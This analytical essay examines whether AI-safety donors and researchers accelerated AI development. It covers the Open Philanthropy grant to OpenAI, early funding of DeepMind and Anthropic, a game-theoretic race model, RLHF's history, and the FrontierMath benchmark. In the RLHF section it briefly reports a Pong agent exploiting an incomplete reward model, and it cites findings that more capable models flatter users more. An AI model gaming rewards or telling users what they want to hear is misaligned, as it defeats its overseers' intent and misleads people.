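Within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman had argued that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI more than money for the board seat. If $30 million meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must have wanted something else from the deal, and it got the approval of a respected funder in the field. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he argued that donors who looked to Open Philanthropy for guidance would see OpenAI as its favourite safety project.

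Readers of Hoffman's post objected that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that nobody was claiming the partnership proved OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was less worried about people who already knew the subject than about someone who arrived a year later and had to decide where to put resources. That person, he said, would see OpenAI listed among the funder's safety grants and hear no criticism from the other groups the funder supported.

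One commenter suggested that the grant might be a significant share of the money OpenAI actually had available. Hoffman thought this would make matters worse, since Open Philanthropy would then be "substantially scaling up an organization with a mission of increasing AI risk". The tax filings support the commenter's suggestion. This weakens Hoffman's original argument, which depended on the grant being trivial, but strengthens his second argument, that the grant would substantially expand a harmful organization.

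His fallback argument relies on a harsh description of OpenAI that Open Philanthropy rejected. But his point about endorsement holds even if that description is wrong, because a funder can provide useful money and also lend its good name. Open Philanthropy did lend its name when it publicly said that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. Nine years later, Christiano was more careful, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify. He also said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Open Philanthropy could have attached a similar warning to its grant and still taken a board seat, although OpenAI might have been less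 eager to offer the seat.

The endorsement may also have helped OpenAI recruit. Critics say that people who cared about AI risk went to work there because the field's most prominent funder had approved of it, and that some of them ended up improving capabilities. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would open up careers in safety research, so an effect on recruitment would not be surprising. In 2018 OpenAI paid several of its researchers around $400,000 each, so a year of the grant was worth about 25 such salaries. By that rough measure, if the funder's approval brought in 25 capable people who would otherwise have worked outside AI, their labour mattered about as much as the money.

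The grant could have had a larger effect by drawing people to OpenAI than through the money itself, but it is debatable whether that effect was good or bad. Nobody has published a count of the people it drew, and the best-known cases, Amodei and Christiano, don't fit the claim well because they were at OpenAI before the grant. Some recruits must have done useful safety work, or left with knowledge that they used elsewhere. People at OpenAI also helped develop the method of training models with human feedback, and the later dispute over it is partly about whether such work served safety or capabilities.

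Karnofsky answered the criticism in January 2023, ten months before the board crisis, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress, other things being equal, "gives us less time to prepare", which he called bad. This was a change of emphasis from 2016. But he denied that OpenAI was a negative force overall. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the dangers of AI than the company that would have done similar work in its place.

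He also judged the grant separately from the company. He said much of the grant's purpose was "getting to be part of their early decision making", and he saw benefits in that. He called OpenAI's effect on the world highly debatable and said that no philanthropist can avoid unintended consequences, though a responsible one tries hard to understand the downsides before making a large commitment. He gave no example of a decision that the board seat had changed.

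His comparison with a less careful rival is reasonable, but it is an argument for OpenAI's existence, and the grant did not create OpenAI. If OpenAI would have grown anyway, Open Philanthropy deserves neither blame for everything the company did nor credit for its good precedents. The grant then has to be judged by weighing what Karnofsky achieved as a director against the few months of extra money it gave OpenAI and the trust people placed in the company because Open Philanthropy did.

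## Did people worried about AI risk help start the companies now racing to build it?

People worried about AI risk helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave DeepMind an introduction and some early capital. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it money. Their role was largest at Anthropic, since its founders and several of its first large investors came from the same circle. Helping to start a laboratory gave them a better chance to change the course of the technology than funding an existing one, as Open Philanthropy did with its grant to OpenAI.

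Their involvement probably made powerful AI arrive sooner, though nobody can measure well how much sooner. Whether it also made AI more dangerous depends largely on whether these companies have been more careful than the ones that would have taken their place. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 makes that harder to believe than it was in 2021.

### An introduction for DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, an aim that few investors then took seriously. The Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who did. Remmelt (2023) writes in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* that the Summit enabled Hassabis and Legg to pitch their company to Peter Thiel, who became its biggest investor. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*,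 credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind with Thiel and with inspiring one of the company's co-founders.

People who gave to the Singularity Institute in those years presumably thought they were funding warnings about AGI and a theory of how to make it safe. They also supported an organisation whose conference helped an AGI company find its main backer. If the meeting with Thiel mattered much, donations that were very small in total had a major side effect.

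Tallinn and Musk put seed money into DeepMind as private investors. Tallinn invests in AI companies mainly to influence their decisions, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. Any influence he had as a DeepMind shareholder ended in 2014, when Google bought the company.

DeepMind might well have found other backers. Its founders were impressive enough that Google paid $500 million for the company within four years. But young companies can run out of money while they look for an investor, and in 2010 very few rich people wanted to fund AGI. The introduction could easily have saved DeepMind some months, and there is a smaller chance it saved the company.

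### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk. He has long said he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, because he thought Google was far ahead and its leaders did not take the danger seriously enough. In January 2015 he attended a conference on AI risk held by the Future of Life Institute, and he gave the institute $10 million that year. OpenAI's founders announced the lab in December.

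The conference may have strengthened Musk's fears, or introduced him to people who shared them, but he was already worried when he went. Thiel, the investor whom DeepMind had met through the Singularity Institute, also played a part in the creation of a competitor to DeepMind. Hagey reports that Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI.

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI and did not buy shares. He also helped choose what kind of organisation it would be, which probably mattered more than the money.

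He reasoned that if somebody was going to build AGI, no single company should control it. In 2011, Tallinn had likewise wanted many more safety-conscious groups, but he does not seem to have explained how they could exist without adding to the competition he also feared.

### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Their leader, Dario Amodei, had warned ten years earlier on the call with Tallinn that people trying to defuse a bomb they did not understand might set it off.

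Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million and valued the company at about $461 million. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, drawing on CNBC's reporting, adds that he and Amodei had grown close through effective altruism, and that people familiar with the investment said he did not expect it to be profitable.

Moskovitz invested too. NDTV Profit reports that he did so through Open Philanthropy, whereas Remmelt lists it as an investment by Moskovitz. The difference matters because a philanthropic organisation would have had to justify the money as a way to do good, while a private investor would not. Either way, Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, now had a financial interest in one of the companies whose risks Open Philanthropy studied.

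Before investing in Anthropic, Tallinn took an unusual precaution to avoid speeding up AI. According to Ámbito, he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital funds first, so that he could replace another investor rather than add to Anthropic's funding. If this worked, his investment didn't make Anthropic grow faster, and it gave the company an investor who cared about safety instead of one who might have pressed for quick profits.

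Tallinn's plan has a weakness, because an investor he displaced from Anthropic could put the same money into another AI company. Total investment in AI would then rise by about as much as if Tallinn had invested without displacing anyone, although more of it would go to Anthropic's rivals. The precaution works fully only if the displaced investor then keeps that money out of AI.

Of all the early support for Anthropic, FTX's investment is the most likely to have made the company grow faster. In 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic, four times as much as the company's whole first round. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist until the exchange collapsed that November. Other investors would probably have offered less or taken longer, because ChatGPT had not yet appeared and Anthropic had no product.

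FTX's bankruptcy managers halted a sale of the stake in June 2023, then sold it in 2024 to repay creditors. Tallinn, who had paid $60 million over the two rounds, still held 1.15% of Anthropic after its last private round in May 2026, according to Ámbito. Anthropic raised $65 billion in that round at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's at the time, according to Fortune's *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026).

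Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That figure includes stock options and similar claims; without them, the value was about $1.1 trillion (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*). The underwriters then bought extra shares, bringing the proceeds to $93.5 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). Partners including Google and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock.

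Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and Tallinn's stake was briefly worth $21 billion, or 350 times what he paid. Five days later the shares closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). At that price his stake was worth about $15 billion, though restrictions may keep him from selling for up to a year.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The first round and FTX's investment together come to about 0.4% of that. They mattered more than that share suggests, because Anthropic had little other money in its first two years and could not have attracted the later billions without surviving them.

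Karnofsky contributed differently, by joining Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He brought a reputation for careful thought about AI risk. His move also makes his 2016 worry about an echo chamber more pressing, because several people from Open Philanthropy and its circle of advisers have taken jobs at Anthropic or invested in it.

### Why one more competitor can matter

Nobody knows how much Anthropic or OpenAI has sped up its rivals, but a simple model shows how an extra company can make a race more dangerous even if no company is reckless.

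Suppose each company has a fixed budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making that AGI safe. The first company to build AGI wins a prize if the AGI is safe. If it causes a disaster, every company suffers, including the careful ones. A company that spends more on safety therefore protects everyone but lowers its own chance of winning.

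If the same total budget is split among more companies, each company's own caution protects it less, because its rivals' mistakes can still harm it. Each company therefore shifts money towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a disaster is more likely when it does.

To put illustrative numbers on this, let the prize be worth 1 and let a disaster cost every company 1. Let *s* be the share of its budget that a company spends on speed, and assume that its AGI would cause a disaster with probability *s*. A company with budget *R* reaches AGI at a rate of *Rs* per period, and future gains and losses are discounted at a rate of 1 per period. When *n* identical companies each make the best choice given what the others do, *s* solves

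1 + [(*n* − 1)*R* − 4]*s* − (3*n* − 1)*Rs*² = 0.

The table divides a total budget of 6 equally, and then doubles every company's budget.

| Number of companies | Chance of disaster when AGI arrives | Average wait, in periods | Chance of disaster after budgets double | Average wait after budgets double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.00 | 14% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.73 | 22% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.67 | 25% | 0.33 |
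| 6 | 27% | 0.61 | 28% | 0.30 |

More money always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the danger when there are fewer than three companies and increases it when there are more than three. With one or two, a company can expect to gain from the race. A larger budget improves its prospects, so it can be more patient and spend a bigger share on safety. With more than three, every company can expect to lose, and all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Each still races, because a company that stopped alone would give up its chance of winning and still be exposed to the others' mistakes. Extra money then makes rivals faster and waiting more dangerous, so each company hurries more.

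The founders of Anthropic could object that they did not mean to be an ordinary competitor. The model can include such a company. With two companies that have a budget of 2 each, the chance of disaster is 23% and the average wait for AGI is 1.08 periods. If a third company enters with the same budget and behaves like the others, the chance of disaster rises to 25% and the wait falls to 0.67 periods. But if the newcomer commits to spending only 10% of its budget on speed, whatever its rivals do, the chance of disaster falls to 21%. AGI still comes sooner than it would without the newcomer, after 0.87 periods on average.

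So a careful entrant can reduce the danger if it keeps its commitment, even though the other two companies respond by hurrying slightly more. It wins only about one race in six. Real companies also share safety research and lobby for regulation, which the model doesn't include. A safety-minded company might do most of its good in those ways.

### Would other laboratories have appeared anyway?

Remmelt asked what would have happened without the early funding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He added that he tended to think this effect was larger than other people he talked to did, and that the funding had very little effect by comparison.

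OpenAI's history gives his guess some support. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic were among the scientists who published evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, but Google did not treat chatbots as urgent until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If the people most eager to build larger models had stayed away from OpenAI, Google might have waited even longer.

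On the other hand, AI was already advancing without the help of people worried about its risks. In 2012, a university group in Toronto with no particular connection to AI risk produced the result that convinced many computer scientists of the power of neural networks. Google and Facebook were hiring neural network researchers in large numbers before OpenAI existed, and chips were getting faster every year. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that a less careful company would probably have done similar work in OpenAI's place.

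Both sides may be right, because one is mostly talking about when powerful AI would arrive and the other about whether it would arrive at all. Google's caution before ChatGPT suggests that a particular group of people could change the timing by a year or more. Google and others responded quickly afterwards, which suggests that they had most of what they needed and that the delay could not have lasted very long. The lower end of Greenblatt's range seems more plausible than three years, since a demonstration by any other company could have set off the same response.

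The funders would be responsible for only part of that effect. Greenblatt was estimating the contribution of everyone at OpenAI with certain motives, many of whom would have gone there without a donor's encouragement. The funders' share would come from helping to build the community that produced these people and directed them to the laboratories. Remmelt lists some of the ways this happened, such as job recommendations from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the move of thinkers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind.

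The meeting with Thiel at the Singularity Summit may not have been necessary for the companies that followed. Thiel's investment could have made DeepMind possible, DeepMind's success could have led to OpenAI, and OpenAI's behaviour could have led to Anthropic, but each step might have happened without the one before. If, to invent some odds, each of those three links had an even chance of being necessary, the meeting had a one-in-eight chance of being necessary for Anthropic.

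Even a large acceleration would not settle whether the community did harm, because people who agree on every historical fact could still disagree about how to weigh speed against safety. Greenblatt thought that its members had probably done good at OpenAI overall, through their safety work and their influence. Discussing the grant to OpenAI with another commenter, Nick Laing, he said he would gladly accept a race that was 0.001% faster in return for an OpenAI that was 5% more focused on alignment, although he believed the real acceleration was much greater. Laing instinctively felt that a race just 0.1% faster would do more harm than the 5% would do good, but he was so unsure that a decent argument could have changed his mind.

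### How careful has Anthropic been?

Supporters of having a safety-minded laboratory among those building the most advanced AI argue that it can study the most dangerous systems directly, show competitors that precautions are practical, and speak to governments with an authority that outsiders lack. To do all of this, it has to keep up with the leading companies, and it may become more like them as it tries harder to do so.

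Anthropic did once hold back, to its own real disadvantage. Singh writes in *Anthropic* that the founders kept its chatbot, Claude, from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and started one. Anthropic launched Claude a few months later, in early 2023, and the two companies have competed closely ever since. The episode is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about racing, but their restraint achieved little because a rival was ready to go ahead.

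By 2026 Anthropic was less willing to make such sacrifices. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing the dangers of its models, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

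A promise to pause only when well ahead gives the public little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A defender could make the serious argument that a pause by one company achieves nothing if a less careful one takes the lead. But that argument applied just as much when Anthropic made the pledge, and Anthropic had presented itself as a company that would behave differently from its rivals under pressure.

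In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too.

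His reply is some of the best evidence for having a safety-minded company at the frontier. Academics and charities had asked for similar things for years, and it is hard to imagine the head of OpenAI matching a pledge from one of them within days. But the promise covers only letting evaluators in, and neither company promised to slow down on its own.

Anthropic confirmed this when it filed to go public the following month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will bring in the evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also concludes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many people who worry about AI consider using AI to build better AI the most dangerous kind of acceleration. Amodei can want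 everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without contradicting himself, and the companies in the model also refuse when there are too many of them. But a company in that position is no longer the careful entrant that made the model's race safer.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could lead to new biological weapons and could develop beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint. Mowshowitz objects that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a sales document written with lawyers, so its tone is weak evidence of what the founders believe, and the business plan is a better guide to what they intend to do.

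Anthropic's legal structure gives its founders a good deal of freedom to put safety before profit. Like OpenAI now, it is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

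The OpenAI directors who challenged the chief executive in 2023 lost because the staff sided with him. Anthropic's founders are much better protected against outside investors than those directors were against the staff, but it is less clear who could stop the founders if they became reckless. Early investors who hoped for influence have little formal power to do so, since even Tallinn owned only about 1% of the company.

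The founders also have more money at stake than they did in 2021. They sold more than 23 million shares in the public offering, according to WLRN. Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and the founders still own far more. Slowing down would now put a great deal of their money at risk, though this does not show that money has changed their judgement.

Tallinn, one of the field's earliest donors, is in a similar position. On the first day of trading, Anthropic shares made up about 94% of his estimated fortune of $22.4 billion. Ámbito suggests that he may fund AI risk research with that money once he is free to sell, and he could fund far more of it than he could in 2011. Until then, most of his future giving depends on the success of a company in the race he feared.

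## Has safety research made AI more capable?

Safety research can speed up AI even when its funders have no stake in an AI company. A method that gets a system to do what people want also makes the system more useful and easier to sell. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about AI risk developed it for large systems, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

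RLHF probably brought powerful AI closer, and estimates from well-informed people range from a few days to a few months. AI companies paid for most of that work, so the early funders' grants deserve little of the blame or credit. Donors have been more directly involved in measuring AI progress. They helped pay for tests that could show companies what to improve, but the evidence that measurement has sped up AI development is weaker than the evidence that RLHF has.

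### Why a safer system is easier to sell

Alignment researchers and paying customers want much the same thing from a language model. The model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. At that stage, it may respond to a question with five more questions, because a web page might continue that way. Training it to answer the question makes it both better aligned and more valuable.

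Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do 80% of the tasks its users set but follows their instructions only half the time. It then gives a useful result for 40% of the tasks. Training it to follow instructions 90% of the time would raise that to 72%, although the model would have learned no new skill. Without that training, even a model that could do every task would reach only 50%.

Even if such a model is no more capable than before, it earns more money, which the company can spend on larger models that are more capable. Its success may also lead other companies to compete.

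### How RLHF works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that earn more. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward. This is easy for a game with a score but very hard for a task like scrambling an egg, and a slightly wrong rule can teach the program to earn rewards in ways nobody wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with human judgement. Their system ran three processes side by side:

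1. A program acts in a game or simulation and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. Its predictions supply the reward in step 1.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If two clips have totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

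*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

With the reward model, people need to judge less than 1% of what the program does. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well on standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. It was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip, but a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

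The experiments also showed how the method can fail. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. The program was exploiting a reward model that had captured only part of what people wanted.

The team had both safety and usefulness in mind, and it was clear from the start that the method might have commercial uses. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the result, presented it as "one step towards building safe AI systems". In the paper, Christiano and colleagues also wrote that solving the problem of hard-to-specify goals would greatly expand the impact of reinforcement learning.

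### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
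3. The language model wrote new replies to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time.

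The improvement also took little computing. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models, which gave investors a strong commercial argument for safety research.

Some of the gains were in safety. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But its obedience could also make it more harmful. When the team told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

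InstructGPT also did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, and the team worked to reduce it because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. That reasoning is sensible, but it is awkward for anyone who fears fast progress, because the safety methods companies have most reason to adopt, those with the lowest alignment tax and the most benefit to sales, are also the most likely to speed up AI.

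According to OpenAI, it later trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

### How much sooner did powerful AI come?

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had wanted researchers to build the simple method first, so that they could study its failures and move on to better methods, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check unaided. He argued that the harm from faster progress was small, because training a model to imitate good replies worked nearly as well and other people would have adopted RLHF before long.

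He later made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He commented on Christiano's post that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared ChatGPT's effect to that of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

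They disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16, because he expected much of the new money to go straight into building AGI and saw a small chance that the race had changed drastically. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate implies that it brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought RLHF had made very little difference, because a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would have had almost the same effect.

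OpenAI had published the InstructGPT results eight months before ChatGPT, and they caused far less excitement, so RLHF alone did not make ChatGPT a sensation. Christiano pointed to ChatGPT's free, easy-to-use chat interface and to how few people had noticed the progress since GPT-3. He had also seen comparisons between two OpenAI models released in 2022, one trained with RLHF and one without, and thought the difference was real but modest.

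RLHF may still have been necessary. In the InstructGPT tests, raters preferred the model trained with the full method to one trained by imitation alone about 73% of the time. Average quality may also be the wrong measure, since a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot worries most about the worst replies. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which quickly became notorious for hostile replies after its release in February 2023. One well-informed observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the imitation method produced a system nobody could sell. Others answered that Microsoft might have trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is some evidence that RLHF was necessary, but it is only one product, and it was rushed.

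Christiano has the stronger case that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He noted that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have arrived at the same method. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that only Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, had a comparable RLHF programme. His point about the companies is fair, but Christiano and colleagues had cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and described their own main contribution as scaling it up. Any laboratory that wanted a better chatbot could already have found the idea in the literature.

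Another commenter on the same post argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right, but his reply also limits his defence, because someone who discounts the commercial effects of RLHF on the grounds that others would soon have caused them has to discount its safety benefits for the same reason.

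Christiano came close to admitting this. He said the strongest argument against the value of his work was that most methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well until models were about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

He also thought the critics were objecting to the wrong thing. The stronger complaint was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all. The estimates fit that view, since even Habryka's 16 weeks for ChatGPT is well below six months, the low end of Greenblatt's range for everyone at OpenAI motivated by safety.

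Philanthropy's part in this was small and indirect. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper. Donors paid for OpenAI's share of the work, and Open Philanthropy's grant may have covered some of it, though the grant was not specifically for RLHF. By the time of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, OpenAI was spending mostly investors' money.

### When a safety score measures capability

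Other safety research might overlap with capabilities more or less than RLHF does. *Safetywashing* (2024) offers indirect evidence on this. It combined each language model's results on standard tests of ability into a single capabilities score, then measured how closely that score, and the amount of computing used to train the model, correlated with results on safety tests.

About half of the safety tests tracked general capability closely. The pattern differed by subject:

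| As models become more capable | Subjects of the safety tests |
|---|---|
| They usually score much better | Alignment; truthfulness; overseeing AI on tasks that people struggle to check; resisting a fixed set of trick inputs |
| Their scores change little | Bias; resisting attacks adapted to the model; knowing how confident to be |
| They usually score worse | Telling users what they want to hear; holding knowledge useful for making weapons |

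A company can therefore improve its scores on many safety tests just by building a bigger model, and then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety. The study is named after this practice.

These correlations mostly show that more capable models do better on tests with "safety" in the description, not that safety research makes AI more capable. Judging a particular piece of research requires measuring what it adds beyond the usual effect of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truthfulness score normally rises by two points for each point of capability. If a new training method adds three points of capability and ten of truthfulness, six of the ten are what any equally capable model would have gained, and four are a real addition. A funder who fears speeding up AI should look for research that makes a large addition of this kind without raising the capabilities score.

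Even that rule would have missed the main danger of RLHF, which sped up AI by making existing ability easier to use and sell. Tests of ability are poorly suited to detect that effect. InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, did no better than GPT-3 on several standard tests and sometimes did worse, so its capabilities score might barely have moved.

*Safetywashing* concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research and recommends replacing it with measurement. If that is right, donors who funded the theoretical work of groups like MIRI should have funded tests instead, though tests can also speed up AI.

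### FrontierMath and Mechanize

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, gives developers a target and a way to find out which of their ideas work. Companies can also use a high score to attract customers and investors. A funder who pays for a benchmark to warn the public may therefore also be giving companies a useful tool.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its largest listed donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists grants totaling $13.2 million up to April 2024 and about $48 million in all. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians.

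The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public did not learn OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath until OpenAI announced a record score on it that December. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions except a set of 50 that Epoch kept back.

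Many contributors had not known that OpenAI funded FrontierMath. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that Epoch had not told the contractors who wrote the problems, and that some of the paper's named authors probably didn't know. A mathematician who worried about AI might have refused to write problems for OpenAI to use. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems.

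Outsiders can use the 50 hidden questions to check that promise only roughly. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, its score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on the 250 questions OpenAI had seen and about 6 on the 50 hidden ones. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points for anyone to be fairly confident that the model had an unfair advantage on the questions OpenAI had seen.

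OpenAI could also gain from the questions without breaking its promise. It could train two versions of a model, test both on FrontierMath, and continue with the better one. A few hundred hard problems are too few to teach a model much mathematics directly, but they could help a company choose among training methods. This probably made little difference, because OpenAI could easily have hired mathematicians itself. Epoch mainly saved it some trouble and attached an independent organization's name to the results.

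When the benchmark's most difficult tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

In April 2025, three months after the argument over OpenAI's funding, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated work environments where AI systems can practise and developers can test them. Its stated goal is to automate all work. At Epoch, the founders had studied, with donors' support, how fast AI was improving and what held it back, which prepared them well for a business that tries to make AI improve faster.

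For a donor who fears fast progress, Mechanize is a clear example of backfire through people, although the size of the effect is uncertain. AI companies could already buy such material elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about another measure of AI progress, names Scale, Mercor and Surge as firms that a laboratory could hire to supply training tasks. Without Mechanize, its customers would probably have bought more from other suppliers. Mechanize's founders see rapid automation as a benefit and would not accept that anything went wrong.

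Donors, companies and investors paid for different parts of the work:

| Work | Who did it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on games and simulated robots, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI's donors; Google |
| InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | OpenAI, mostly with investors' money |
| Epoch's general research, from 2022 | Epoch AI | Mainly Coefficient Giving |
| 300 FrontierMath questions | Epoch AI | OpenAI |
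| Improvements to FrontierMath, 2025 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, $70,000 |
| Mechanize, 2025 | Former Epoch staff | Private investors |

### Does METR's graph speed up AI?

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. Its best-known product is a graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

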